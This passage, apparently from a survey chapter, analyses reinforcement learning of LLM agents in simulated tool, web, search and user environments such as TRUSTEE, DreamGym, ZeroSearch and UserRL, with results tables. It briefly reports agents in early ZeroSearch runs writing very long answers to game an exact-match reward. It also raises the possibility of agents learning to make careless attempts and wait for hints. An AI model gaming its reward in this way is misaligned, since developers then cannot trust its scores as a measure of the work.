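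The message about the lunch break may also be a hint from a stronger model. o4-mini, which writes the simulated observations, averages 78.6 on the two test sets, while the agent averaged 42.6 before reinforcement learning. Unlike a real calendar, o4-mini has access to the agent's task. Its prompt also contains the task's files, and it is instructed to write a specific observation "explaining success or failure". A model that could probably solve the task itself and has to explain a failure will often write something close to advice.

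If the benefit comes from informative messages, a developer could get it without a simulator by rewriting the real software's error messages. If it comes from the strength of the simulating model, a weak simulator should help much less, and the benefit should shrink as the agent catches up with that model. Li and colleagues ran neither experiment. The reward is another possible cause, since o4-mini also judged the simulated attempts and may have scored them differently from OfficeBench's own checks.

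Hints would help GRPO by making it less likely that every attempt in a group fails, in which case the agent learns nothing. Suppose the agent succeeds in 5% of its attempts at a task without hints and in 15% with them. In a group of 16 attempts, the chance that all fail drops from 44% to 7% ($0.95^{16} \approx 0.44$ and $0.85^{16} \approx 0.07$). The agent then learns from its successful attempts, even though GRPO never trains it to write the hints. It could learn to make careless first attempts and wait for correction, but this doesn't seem to have been the main effect, since its scores also rose on the benchmark's own tasks.

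### A simulator no stronger than the agent

Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, tried a much weaker simulator. In their system, TRUSTEE, the open model Qwen3-8B writes the tasks, answers the tool calls, plays the user and judges the result. The only other input is a collection of descriptions of public web services, and the services themselves don't have to work. Tang and colleagues trained three agents this way, including Qwen3-8B itself.

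Training ran for 200 updates, each with 16 tasks and eight attempts per task, for a total of 25,600 attempts. Tang and colleagues estimate that the simulator produced on the order of $10^8$ tokens in one training run, or roughly 4,000 per attempt. Generating that many tokens with the strongest commercial models would be expensive, but the simulator, Qwen3-8B, ran on four graphics processors alongside the four that trained the agent.

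A single number from 1 to 100 sets the difficulty of the tasks. Each attempt earns a reward of −1, 0 or 1. The number goes up by three if the average reward in a batch is above 0.5, and down by three if it is below 0. Higher numbers bring more tools to choose from (up to ten), longer conversations, vaguer users, less detailed instructions for the agent and a stricter judge. At the lowest level, the judge checks only whether the agent did what the user wanted. At the highest, it also checks for wrong tool use, invented facts, redundant calls and wordiness.

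The next table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. The first two tests come from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which checks whether a model calls the right tools with the right arguments. EnvScaler is the code-backed system described earlier. The last column gives Tang and colleagues' test results for the Qwen3-8B agent that Li and colleagues trained with Simia and released.

| Test | Before training | TRUSTEE | EnvScaler | Simia |
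|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, "Live" single-turn calls | 80.31 | 82.16 | 81.20 | 46.20 |
| BFCL, multi-turn | 39.88 | 46.38 | 44.50 | 2.00 |
| τ²-Bench, airline | 24.00 | 26.00 | 24.00 | 38.00 |
| τ²-Bench, retail | 42.98 | 45.61 | 42.11 | 35.09 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom | 15.79 | 17.54 | 8.77 | 3.51 |

TRUSTEE improved the agent on every test. The percentages imply that the τ²-Bench test sets have 50, 114 and 114 tasks, in which case the gains there are only one, three and two tasks. The 6.5-point gain on multi-turn calls is the strongest evidence, because it would mean about 52 more successes on 800 tasks. The results for a smaller agent, Qwen3-4B, were more mixed. EnvScaler beat TRUSTEE on four of the six tests, but its training took 132 hours, compared with 26 for TRUSTEE.

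These results count against the idea that simulated training works only because a strong model teaches a weak one. Tang and colleagues also replaced the simulator with a 397-billion-parameter model, and the Qwen3-8B agent did worse, scoring 41.25 on multi-turn calls. Across three agents and three BFCL tests, the larger simulator gave better results in only two of nine comparisons. They suggest that compressing the larger model to fit their hardware may have hurt its performance.

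The simulator can still pass on hints without being stronger, because its prompt contains information that the agent can't see. It has a description of the user's goal when it answers a tool call, and the judge also has a list of the tools that the agent should use. Tang and colleagues argue that the agent learns from this difference in information rather than from a difference in ability. When they hid the user's goal from the simulator and the judge, the multi-turn score fell from 46.38 to 43.00, still above the 39.88 before training. Access to the goal therefore seems to account for about half of the gain, though the experiment can't separate its effect on the simulator's responses from its effect on the rewards.

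Another of their experiments suggests that such scores vary considerably between training runs. Fixing every aspect of difficulty at its highest level from the start gave 41.50 on multi-turn calls, while doing this for only the number of tools gave 27.38 and for only the type of user gave 32.75. It would be odd if making one aspect hard lowered the score far more than making all of them hard. The aspects may interact in some unexpected way, but noise is a simpler explanation, and noise that large would also make the 6.5-point gain less certain.

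A simulator could in principle also fix GRPO's crude credit assignment by scoring each action as it responds. TRUSTEE's simulator does this, but training on the scores lowered the 4B agent's multi-turn result from 35.62 to 33.00. Tang and colleagues call their method naïve. It gave even mediocre actions a positive advantage, so the advantages in a batch did not average to zero.

The Simia results are more worrying. The agent that Li and colleagues released beat the original Qwen3-8B on airline tasks but was worse everywhere else, including retail, which it had trained for. Tang and colleagues describe this as severe overfitting. However, the released agent also went through imitation learning, which may have caused the problem instead of the simulated reinforcement learning. Some models in the study scored nearly zero on BFCL until Tang and colleagues changed how they presented the tools,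 so part of the drop may come from the format in which the agent writes its calls. The two teams also report different retail scores for the untrained model, 31.6 in Li and colleagues' tests and 42.98 in Tang and colleagues'. Still, the score on one test fell from 39.88 to 2.00 after training, so the agent has probably lost some ability, and tests on the training domain alone would have hidden this.

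TRUSTEE's tasks are easy to simulate. The agent gets at most six turns, and most of the tools only look something up, so the simulator rarely has to keep track of what an earlier call changed. Tang and colleagues say it is unknown whether language models' simulations of tools that book flights or write files would be good enough to train on.

### Four thousand simulated computers

The OpenClaw experiment in *Qwen-AgentWorld* used tasks of that harder kind. OpenClaw is an open-source platform for agents that handle digital chores such as scheduling, sorting email, browsing and managing files. The Qwen team trained its simulator without any OpenClaw data.

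The team started from a small pool of real OpenClaw trajectories and reduced each one to the user's request and an initial state, which listed the installed applications, files and accounts. It then varied the states, reworded the requests, adjusted their difficulty and combined several goals into one, until it had about 4,000 environments that existed only as text. For each task, it also generated a list of conditions that should hold at the end and used them to provide the reward. The agent was Qwen3.5-35B, with up to 50 turns per attempt. The team ran the procedure twice, once with its 397B simulator and once with Qwen3.6-Plus, a general model without simulator training.

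| Agent | Claw-Eval | QwenClawBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before simulated training | 65.4 | 47.9 |
| After training against Qwen3.6-Plus | 66.7 | 47.8 |
| After training against Qwen-AgentWorld | 69.7 | 55.0 |

The agent gained 4.3 and 7.1 points with the specialised simulator and almost nothing with the general one. The general model was also less faithful, scoring 50.81 overall on AgentWorldBench against the specialised simulator's 58.71. This suggests that fidelity matters for training, but developers may not need to train a simulator to get it, because GPT-5.4, a general model, was almost as faithful on that benchmark. The team didn't try GPT-5.4 in this experiment. It also didn't train an agent in real OpenClaw environments, so the result doesn't show how training in them would compare.

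This seems to contradict TRUSTEE, where a far larger simulator was no better than an 8B one, but the tasks may explain the difference. A weather lookup has many acceptable answers, and a small model can write one. A better simulator can help more in a 50-turn session with files and email, where it has to keep track of everything the agent has moved, deleted or sent, and a mistake at turn 10 can make the task impossible at turn 40.

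Even the specialised simulator failed in another of the team's experiments. It had no instructions on how to respond at each turn when it simulated MCP tools for a version of the 35B agent. The agent's score on Tool Decathlon, a benchmark of multi-step tasks across 32 applications, fell from 32.4 to 31.5. On MCPMark, which has 127 tasks, it rose from 21.5 to 24.6, a gain of about four tasks. The Qwen team thinks the simulator had too little information about the environment to respond faithfully. More generally, the team calls the initial state the bottleneck, because simulated training works less well when the simulator has to guess what the computer contains.

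### Websites, with and without the real site

DreamGym offers the broadest comparison between simulated and real-environment training. Chen and colleagues trained three small agents with two algorithms, GRPO and PPO, in three environments:

- **WebShop** is a research copy of an online shop with 1.18 million real products.
- **ALFWorld** is a household world described in text, in which the agent might have to heat an object and put it on a table.
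- **WebArena** consists of working copies of websites such as a forum, a shop and a code-hosting service. The test used a subset of 165 tasks.

"Real" here means the running research software, since none of these experiments used live websites. The simulator was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Chen and colleagues had trained on recordings from each environment.

To decide which tasks the simulator should vary, Chen and colleagues gave each task $\tau$ a value based on the rewards $r^1, \dots, r^n$ of the agent's $n$ attempts at it:

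$$\mathcal{V}_\tau = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (r^i - \bar{r})^2,$$

where $\bar{r}$ is the average reward. They call this reward entropy, although it is the variance, the square of the $\sigma$ in GRPO's formula. With rewards of 0 and 1 it equals $\bar{r}(1-\bar{r})$. A task that the agent solves in none or all of four attempts has value 0, one solved once has 0.1875, and one solved twice has 0.25, the maximum. The simulator then writes variations of the tasks with the highest values, and a fixed limit on their share of each batch keeps the original tasks in the mix.

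Choosing tasks this way removes those that are too easy and those that may be impossible, since a mixed result shows that the agent can succeed. PPO doesn't group attempts at the same task, so when using it, Chen and colleagues cluster similar tasks and calculate the value for each cluster. A task can also get mixed rewards because the simulator judges it inconsistently. The method can't distinguish such a task from one of medium difficulty, so it may lead to more tasks of the kind that the simulator judges least consistently.

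The table gives the success rates with GRPO, in per cent. Real-environment training used about 80,000 steps of interaction.

| Agent | WebShop, real | WebShop, simulated | ALFWorld, real | ALFWorld, simulated | WebArena, real | WebArena, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 62.1 | 59.3 | 65.3 | 62.1 | 7.3 | 13.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 65.0 | 63.9 | 70.9 | 66.3 | 6.1 | 9.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 66.1 | 68.3 | 79.8 | 71.0 | 6.1 | 12.7 |

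Chen and colleagues describe DreamGym as on par with real-environment training on WebShop and ALFWorld. That is fair for WebShop, where simulated training was 1.7 points behind on average over both algorithms and ahead in two of the six comparisons. It overstates the ALFWorld results, where simulated training was behind in all six comparisons, by 5.6 points on average and nearly nine at worst. ALFWorld's household environment runs on fixed rules, so a program can simulate it perfectly with little compute, and using a language model instead adds little.

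On WebArena, agents trained in simulation outperformed agents trained in the real environment in all six comparisons, but their success rates were low. They completed 15 to 24 of the 165 tasks (9.1% to 14.5%), compared with 8 to 12 after real-environment training. Chen and colleagues write that their agents exceed a 30% success rate on WebArena, which contradicts these figures from their results table. The 30% probably refers to the relative improvement claimed in the paper's abstract.

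The real-environment runs on WebArena also had severe handicaps. Chen and colleagues could operate only four servers, which limited them to four attempts at a time, and they had to restart the servers by hand after each pass through the tasks. Some attempts failed to run properly, and WebArena's own checker scored some tasks wrongly, but all of this data stayed in the training set. The comparison therefore reflects the difficulty of training on WebArena more than how well a simulator replaces it. A developer with the same four servers would face the same handicaps, though. In the WebArena experiments, simulated training took a third to a fifth of the effort of real-environment training, counting both the collection of attempts and GPU time.

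Chen and colleagues list DreamGym's use of real data as zero, but this counts only the data the agent collected during reinforcement learning. The simulator had learned from 3,600 recorded trajectories for WebShop, 5,200 for ALFWorld and 4,800 for WebArena. At about ten steps each, that is 36,000 to 52,000 real steps per environment, roughly half as many as the real-environment runs used. A developer can reuse the recordings to train many agents, and the simulator also works with fewer of them. With 10,000 recorded steps, the WebShop agent succeeded more than half the time.

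Each part of the system contributed to the results. Removing the generated tasks lowered success from 63.9% to 57.3% on WebShop and from 13.3% to 7.3% on WebArena. Removing the simulator's reasoning had a similar effect (55.8% and 7.3%), and removing its store of past steps had a smaller one (59.2% and 9.7%). On WebArena, either of the first two changes brought the agent down to the level of the best real-environment run, so the advantage there depends on the whole design, not just on having a simulator.

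### How much of Dyna remains

These systems keep different parts of Dyna's loop, which consists of acting in the real environment, learning directly from that experience, learning a model of the environment, and practicing on the model. The table orders them by how much of the loop they keep, with Deep Dyna-Q, the cinema-ticket agent, as the reference point.

| System | What the simulator gets from real experience | What changes in the simulator while the agent learns | Real responses in the agent's reinforcement learning |
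|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Dyna-Q | Its weights, from the agent's own conversations | Its weights | Yes |
| DreamGym, fully simulated | Its weights, from recordings | Only its store of examples, which grows with simulated steps | No |
| Qwen-AgentWorld on OpenClaw | Its weights, from recordings of other environments, and starting states from real trajectories | Nothing | No |
| Simia on OfficeBench | One example trajectory and the task's files, in the prompt | Nothing | No |
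| TRUSTEE | Nothing beyond tool descriptions | Only the difficulty setting | No |

DynaWeb is named after Dyna. According to the survey by Li and colleagues, its simulator learns from interactions with real websites, and the agent then practises on simulated pages with its current policy. The survey lists DynaWeb among systems whose recorded interactions come from expert models, the untrained agent or random exploration. If the simulator doesn't also learn from what the improving agent does on real sites, DynaWeb resembles DreamGym more than Deep Dyna-Q. The survey classes both DynaWeb and SWE-World, a simulator for software engineering, as digital environments whose states have a fixed structure, such as lists of page elements or JSON records.

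None of the last four systems in the table uses the agent's experience to correct the simulator. Sutton's agent could correct its model by walking into the new wall, but an agent in TRUSTEE encounters only what the simulator generates. As the agent improves, it starts to take actions that are rare in the recordings, so the simulator has less data for predicting their results. The agent in Deep Dyna-Q lost its early lead when its customer model was not updated.

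A general language model contains much more knowledge than the small network that imitated cinema customers, so its errors may take longer to matter. But the experiments so far are short (64 updates for Simia and 200 for TRUSTEE), and a frozen simulator's errors may appear only in longer runs.

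## Simulated search engines and deliberately altered environments

A simulated search engine has to make claims about the real world, whereas a simulated shop can invent an order number that matters only within one attempt. If an agent asks who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, the simulator must produce a name, which may be wrong. Li and colleagues observe in their survey that responses in any text environment depend on background facts. Search results depend on little else, which is probably why search was the hardest environment for every simulator on AgentWorldBench.

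The agent may also know the answer already. In *ZeroSearch* (Sun, Qiao and colleagues, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions without a search engine got 27% of the test questions right, compared with 41% for the same model trained to search. Rewarding correct answers therefore often rewards attempts in which the search made no difference.

If the agent doesn't know the answer, it may learn claims that the simulator made up. The update covers only the agent's own text, but the agent restates those claims in its reasoning, and a reward makes the restated sentences more likely. Zuo and colleagues warn that an agent trained on an imitation of a real search engine may later treat invented facts as true, though they don't measure how often this happens.

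### ZeroSearch

Sun and colleagues published ZeroSearch in May 2025 and tested it on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They prompt the simulator to act as Google and write five documents of about 30 words each. The prompt also contains the question the agent is trying to answer and the correct answer. One word in the prompt, "useful" or "noisy", sets the quality of the documents.

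To teach the simulator to respond to that word, Sun and colleagues first had a language model answer questions with a real search engine, and saved its queries and the documents returned. A judge labelled a document useful if it contained enough information to answer the query, and noisy if it did not. They then trained the simulator to reproduce each document with its label in the prompt. A noisy document in this sense is unhelpful, but not necessarily false. *DeepStress* (2026), which tests search agents instead of training them, uses a simulator that lets researchers set the trustworthiness, relevance and factual accuracy of documents independently.

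A simulated search engine that has the correct answer can still get other facts wrong in the documents it writes. For the Tour de France question, one "useful" result correctly puts Tom Dumoulin second but lists Geraint Thomas, who won the race, as third. The agent earns its reward for answering "Tom Dumoulin" whether or not the other placings are correct.

The share of noisy results rises during training. At step $i$ of $m$, the simulator receives the word "noisy" with probability

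$$p_i = p_s + \frac{b^{i/m} - 1}{b - 1}(p_e - p_s),$$

where $p_s$ and $p_e$ are the starting and final probabilities and $b = 4$. For the 7B agents, the probability went from 0 to 0.75. Halfway through training the fraction is $(2-1)/3$, so the probability is only 0.25, and most of the increase comes late. The agent first learns how to call the search engine and use what it returns, and later has to cope with results that don't help.

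The reward is the F1 score, which measures word overlap. It is twice the number of words the agent's answer shares with the correct one, divided by the total number of words in both. If the correct answer is "Tom Dumoulin", the name alone scores 1, while a ten-word answer that includes it scores 4/12, or 0.33. Sun and colleagues chose this measure because agents in early runs with an exact-match reward wrote very long answers to improve their chance of including the right one.

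The table compares ZeroSearch with Search-R1, which uses the same kind of training with real Google results. It gives the average percentage of correct answers across seven question sets. All the agents used real Google during testing.

| Agent | Trained with Google | Trained with the simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 39.51 | 40.93 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 38.17 | 39.08 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, base | 32.81 | 34.47 |
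| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction-tuned | 28.13 | 31.70 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 34.21 | 36.07 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruction-tuned | 30.48 | 30.98 |

The simulator is ahead in all six comparisons, but usually by less than two points. The percentages are consistent with six test sets of 500 questions and one of 72, so a lead of 1.5 points in any single comparison could easily be chance. Sun and colleagues also set the noise levels separately for each model, an adjustment that Google doesn't offer. The results support the claim that a simulator can replace the search engine in this kind of training, but are weaker evidence that it is better.

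A crude simulator was enough for most of the improvement. The 3B base model scored 8.82 before training and 18.54 after training without search. Training with an untuned 3B simulator raised the score to 29.44, compared with 34.47 for a fine-tuned 14B simulator and 32.81 for Google. Much of what the agent learned was probably how to write a query, read the results and give a short answer, none of which requires very accurate documents.

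Sun and colleagues also credit the gradual increase in noise, since a run with a constant noise probability of 0.5 scored 32.59, compared with 34.47 for the gradual run. However, the 3B Qwen agent's noise probability never rose above 0.25 in the gradual run. The constant run was therefore noisier throughout, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the schedule from that of the amount of noise.

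A 12-hour training run made about 64,000 queries. Sun and colleagues put the cost of answering them at $586.70 through SerpAPI, a commercial service that returns Google's results, and at $70.80 for the graphics processors that ran the 14B simulator. The saving depends on the price of search. SerpAPI's cost here is about $9 per thousand queries, but Qu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LiteResearcher*, list another service, Serper, at $1 per thousand. At that price, the same queries would cost $64, slightly less than the simulator.

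### A local copy of the web

LiteResearcher avoids invented facts by storing real pages. Qu and colleagues collected about 32 million pages from more than a million domains and built a local search engine and page reader for them. To create a training task, a language model writes a question and answer from a Wikipedia or BBC News article. A live search engine then finds related pages to add to the collection. Qu and colleagues delete the original article, so the agent has to find the answer from other pages.

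Agents made 45.8 million searches and opened 27.4 million pages during training. Qu and colleagues estimate that commercial services would have charged between $59,000 and $243,000 for this. They count their own marginal cost as zero, which leaves out the hardware and the work of building the collection. At ZeroSearch's rate of about $1.10 per thousand queries, simulating the searches alone with a language model would have cost around $50,000.

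Their 4B agent scored 55.6% on GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, after learning to imitate a stronger agent. Reinforcement learning on the local pages raised its score to 71.3%, tested with live search and browsing. AgentCPM-Explore, another 4B agent, trained on the live internet and reached 63.9%. Only 3.8 points of that came from reinforcement learning, and its developers said the unstable environment was a major source of noise in the rewards. The two systems differ in more than their environments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training locally.

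Real pages remove the risk of learning false facts from a simulator, but the agent may still know the answers from earlier training. Qu and colleagues reduce this problem by having the current agent attempt each question eight times and discarding the questions it always gets right. They also discard questions it never gets right.

In *SearchGym* (2026), a language model writes the documents from a fixed sheet of facts. The model can add incidental detail but can't introduce a relationship that isn't on the sheet. This keeps the documents consistent with one another, whereas separate calls to an unconstrained simulator might produce contradictory ones.

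### Invented worlds

Zuo and colleagues had the simulator invent the world that the agent searches. This is a form of controlled simulation, in which written instructions make the simulator withhold information, inject errors or invent facts. The team produced 1,000 worlds in four steps:

1. It collected documents about a subject and designed database tables based on them.
2. A language model filled the tables with 300 to 500 rows of invented, mutually consistent facts.
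3. A program queried the database to extract an answer.
4. A language model wrote a question with that answer.

One world contains a ranking of the smartphone market in 2029 that lists invented models from real brands. Automated checks confirm that the invented facts do not turn up in real searches.

The agent can't answer such questions from memory, so it has to search. It is also less likely to confuse the invented facts with real ones, although a false ranking of real brands resembles a factual claim more than a wholly fictional company does. The simulator's task is easier too, because it has no real web to contradict and only has to stay consistent with the world's specification and its own earlier responses. On AgentWorldBench, consistency was one of the simulators' two strongest dimensions, and factuality was the weakest.

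The database gives each question a definite answer, but the simulator still writes the search results. Zuo and colleagues describe the simulator as extending a compact specification of the world, so it presumably has to make up whatever the specification leaves out. The simulator also has the answer the agent is looking for, and in its reasoning it checks that results for an unrelated query don't accidentally reveal that answer.

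A further instruction requires the snippets, the short extracts under each search result, to "tease information without fully answering". Each page of results mixes highly relevant, moderately relevant and background material. The agent has to rephrase its queries, open pages and combine partial results.

The team tested the agents on WideSearch, 200 tasks that require compiling a table of information from the real web. Item F1 measures the accuracy of individual cells, and row F1 measures whether the agent gets complete rows.

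| Agent | Item F1 before | Item F1 after | Row F1 before | Row F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 35B | 34.02 | 50.31 | 13.72 | 24.21 |
| Qwen3.5, 397B | 70.11 | 73.98 | 45.69 | 51.74 |

The smaller agent gained 16.3 points on individual cells without seeing a real search result during this training. The larger agent started much higher and gained 3.9 points.

The 35B agent reached an item F1 of 45.6 when it trained against a live search engine, 4.7 points lower than when it trained in the invented worlds. Both runs started from about 34, so training against the live engine still raised the score by more than 11 points. The comparison covers only the first 60 training steps, so the agent with the live engine might have caught up later. Zuo and colleagues used the withholding rule from the start and had no run with ordinary snippets. The advantage of the invented worlds could come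 from the invented facts, the withheld answers or the questions themselves.

### When the simulator's rules become the agent's habits

The two runs also produced agents that search differently. Both agents went from about five searches per attempt to 3.5. But the agent trained in the invented worlds went from opening 2.5 pages per attempt to 4.0, while the agent trained with the live engine went from 2.5 to 1.5. The withholding rule explains the difference, because simulated snippets never contained the whole answer and the agent benefited from opening pages. Real snippets often contained enough to answer, so the agent with the live engine learned to stop there.

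Whether the extra reading is worthwhile depends on the task. Thorough reading helps on WideSearch, where the agent fills in a table with many cells and loses points for each one it leaves empty. For the Tour de France question, a snippet is enough. Qu and colleagues list 7.9 seconds per page for a commercial page reader, so opening 2.5 additional pages one at a time would add about 20 seconds to a question. The pages also take up space in the agent's context.

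A search agent should open a page when the snippet leaves out something it needs. An agent can't learn when to do this under the withholding rule, because every snippet leaves something out. One that always opens pages would earn the same reward as one that first checks whether it needs to. A live engine returns both complete and incomplete snippets, so an agent trained with it can learn to tell them apart, although it can also learn to settle for a snippet that looks sufficient but is wrong. The averages don't show what the agent trained in the invented worlds does when a snippet already contains the answer.

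LiteResearcher's agents also opened more pages as training went on, both in the local environment and when Qu and colleagues tested them on GAIA with live tools. Their search engine was not instructed to withhold anything, but they deleted the source article, which has a similar effect because that page is the most likely to answer the question at once. GAIA scores rose over the same period, which suggests that opening more pages helped there. But the agents also learned to run several searches in parallel and to reason for longer, so the extra reading may not explain the higher scores.

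To train an agent to open pages only when it needs to, a developer could let some simulated snippets answer the question in full and give a small penalty for each page opened, as Deep Dyna-Q did for each dialogue turn.

### Tools that fail on instruction

Zuo and colleagues applied controlled simulation to software tools as well. Their instructions make the simulated tools fail intermittently, split a result over several pages, return incomplete results or carry out only part of a batch of operations. They built each simulator prompt from a task that a strong agent had solved with real tools. The prompt describes the tools and summarises what the agent can't see, such as database contents and account permissions. It also sets out how the simulator should respond at each turn and what final state counts as success.

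The table compares this with plain simulation, the earlier run without turn-by-turn instructions, and breaks the MCPMark results down by type of tool.

| Test | Before | Plain simulation | Controlled simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool Decathlon | 32.4 | 31.5 | 36.1 |
| MCPMark, overall | 21.5 | 24.6 | 33.8 |
| File system | 16.7 | 16.7 | 30.0 |
| Notion (notes) | 25.0 | 32.1 | 42.9 |
| Postgres (database) | 28.6 | 42.9 | 47.6 |
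| WebArena (websites) | 33.3 | 28.6 | 38.1 |
| GitHub (code hosting) | 17.4 | 17.4 | 17.4 |
| Playwright (browser control) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

After training in controlled simulation, the agent solved roughly 15 more of MCPMark's 127 tasks than it had before, mostly tasks involving files, notes and databases. It did not improve on tasks involving GitHub or Playwright.

The Qwen team attributes the gain partly to the injected difficulties, which expose weaknesses that real tools rarely bring out. But the same instructions also told the simulator how the task should end, information the team thought plain simulation lacked. A simulator that has this information is less likely to contradict itself or to make the task impossible by mistake. The team's comparison can't separate the two effects because it doesn't include a run in which the simulator has full information but adds no deliberate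 difficulties.

A program can also inject the failures. In *ParaAgent* (2026), fixed rules check each call and sometimes return a rate limit or a network failure, while a fine-tuned language model answers the valid calls. A cache stores both real and simulated responses for reuse. Such rules let a developer control exactly how often a tool fails, but they can't easily produce subtler problems, such as a report that omits the one figure the agent needs.

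Altering an environment can also make the reward wrong. If the simulator hides a file that the task requires, the best response may be to report the problem, but a judge that checks for the original answer will penalise that response. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses this by changing the request, the set of tools or their output while keeping the correct tool call fixed. A program can check the answer if the correct answer also stays the same, but if the change calls for a different response, a language-model judge assesses it using the original record.

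### Domain randomisation

Robotics researchers face a similar problem, because a simulated robot arm never behaves exactly like a real one. A common remedy is domain randomisation, which randomly varies the simulator's textures, masses, friction and sensor noise during training, over a range wide enough that the real world is likely to fall inside it. Some versions widen the range as the robot improves.

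ZeroSearch resembles this method, since its agent sees both useful and noisy results in proportions that change over time. The withholding rule for snippets differs because it moves the environment to one extreme instead of widening the range, so the agent gets no practice with results like those of a real search engine, whose snippets often give the answer outright. The instructions for tools lie in between, because they vary from task to task but target particular weaknesses.

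Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, applied domain randomisation to tool use without a simulator, by altering the text of training examples. They first measured how well 21 models of up to 32 billion parameters handled problems that users of real agent software had reported. Typing errors and rephrased descriptions lowered accuracy by less than five points. Runtime errors such as timeouts lowered it by about 30 points, and misleading information about tools, such as a distractor tool whose name suggests it is fast or cheap, lowered it by about 40. Larger models were not consistently more robust.

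Zhou and colleagues then trained a 3B model with GRPO on about 4,000 examples with altered requests, tool lists and descriptions. On unaltered tasks it was about as accurate as a model trained on clean examples (64.3% against 63.8%). The drop caused by misleading information shrank from 45.0 points to 33.1, and the drop caused by runtime errors shrank from 31.5 to 23.1, although the training examples contained no runtime errors. Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement on runtime errors to persistence. The model trained on altered examples gave up after an error without another call in about 240 cases, compared with 380 for the model trained on clean examples, but it also made more wrong calls (about 462 compared with 428).

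Part of this improvement only reversed a decline caused by clean training. After a runtime error, the original model was right about 37% of the time. Training on clean examples lowered this to 32%, and training on altered examples raised it to 41%. Randomisation helped more with the kinds of problem included in training. On tasks with misleading tool information, a model scored 18.8% after clean training, 23.0% after training on altered requests and tool lists alone, and 30.3% when the training examples also included misleading information.

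All of these tests use short tasks and give the model one turn to recover from an error. In a long task, persistence could also lead an agent to keep calling a service that is down, and these tests can't measure how often that would happen.

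## Simulated users

A developer can write a shop's order system as code, but not its customers. An agent that serves people has to practise with someone who states a request, answers questions and reacts to mistakes. Hiring people for tens of thousands of practice conversations would be slow and expensive, so a second language model usually plays this role. Deep Dyna-Q used a small neural network as the simulated user when training an agent to book cinema tickets.

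### How a user simulator works

Most user simulators are general language models with a long prompt. An invented prompt for Mei Davis, the customer with the water bottle, might contain five parts:

- **Goal:** return the blue bottle and get the money back on her card.
- **Private facts:** her order number, 4417, and the reason for the return (the lid leaks).
- **Persona:** she is in a hurry and writes short messages.
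- **Disclosure rules:** open with the request alone, give a private fact only when the agent asks for it, and never make one up.
- **Stopping rule:** end the conversation when the agent confirms the return or refuses it.

The agent sees only her messages, and in this version of the task its tools need an order number. A successful attempt goes like this:

1. The simulator writes that she wants to return a water bottle.
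2. The agent has no order number, so it asks for one.
3. The simulator finds 4417 among the private facts and replies with the number alone.
4. The agent fetches the order, sees the bottle, and asks whether the refund should go to her card.
5. The simulator agrees. The agent files the return and tells her, and the simulator writes a marker that ends the conversation.

In another attempt, the agent might guess an order number at step 2 and get an error or a stranger's order. GRPO compares the two attempts and makes the agent more likely to ask for the number. If the simulator had put the order number in its opening message, the agent would have called the tool immediately in both attempts and would not have learned to ask.

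TRUSTEE, the system in which an 8B model plays every role, varies the simulated user's persona during training. Tang and colleagues use three levels of expertise (expert, beginner and novice) and three of ambiguity. Expertise depends on the system's difficulty number, with beginners appearing from 50 and novices only at the maximum of 100, so an agent that doesn't reach 100 gets no practice with novices.

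Simulators also break the rules they are given, for instance by revealing a fact too early. Barres and colleagues (2025) measured this in *τ²-Bench* by reading conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the customer and the agent. They checked whether each customer message followed the general guidelines and the task's instructions, used the customer's tools correctly and continued the conversation naturally. The simulator was much more reliable in the telecom tasks. They attribute this to a design in which the customer's tools and surroundings limit what the customer can do.

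### Three ways to train with them

*APIGen-MT* (2025) uses simulated users to produce examples for a model to imitate. The paper notes that writing a whole conversation in one go is fragile, because one invented detail can ruin it and each turn depends on the results of earlier tool calls. The system therefore generates a blueprint of the task first, then has a simulated user and an agent hold a conversation based on it. The blueprint keeps the task correct without fixing the wording. But the examples don't change once generated, so the simulated user is responding to the agent that produced the data, not the model being trained on it.

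In reinforcement learning, the simulated user replies to the current version of the agent. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has eight practice environments in which a language model writes the user's messages while fixed rules track progress and award points. The agents first imitated conversations in which GPT-4o played both sides, about 1,000 from each of five environments. They then trained with GRPO in the same five environments, with eight attempts per task and at most 16 turns. Qwen3-32B played the user in training and GPT-4o in testing. The table shows the scores of a 4-billion-parameter agent before and after both stages of training.

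| Environment | What the agent has to do | Used in training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | Find out preferences and book accordingly | Yes | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| Turtle | Uncover the hidden twist in a story by asking questions | Yes | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Function | Work out a hidden rule for numbers | Yes | 0.08 | 0.33 |
| τ-bench | Solve customer-service tasks with tools | Yes | 0.04 | 0.20 |
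| Persuasion | Change the user's mind | Yes | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Intention | Clarify a vague request | No | 1.74 | 1.81 |
| Telepathy | Guess what the user is thinking of | No | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Search | Answer questions with a search tool | No | 0.86 | 0.86 |

The average rose from 0.29 to 0.53, but about three quarters of that rise came from the travel tasks, which make up 471 of the 1,010 tests. In the environments where it had not trained, the agent solved five more of 41 guessing games and one more of 125 search questions. It learned the kinds of conversation it practised well, but there is little sign that it got better at dealing with users in general.

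Qian and colleagues compared several ways of adding up the points in an attempt. The best one discounts late points:

$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the number of points earned at turn $t$ and $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a success at turn 3 is worth 0.81 and the same success at turn 10 only 0.39, so the agent has a reason not to waste the user's time. The 4B agent averaged 0.53 with this reward and 0.47 with a plain sum.

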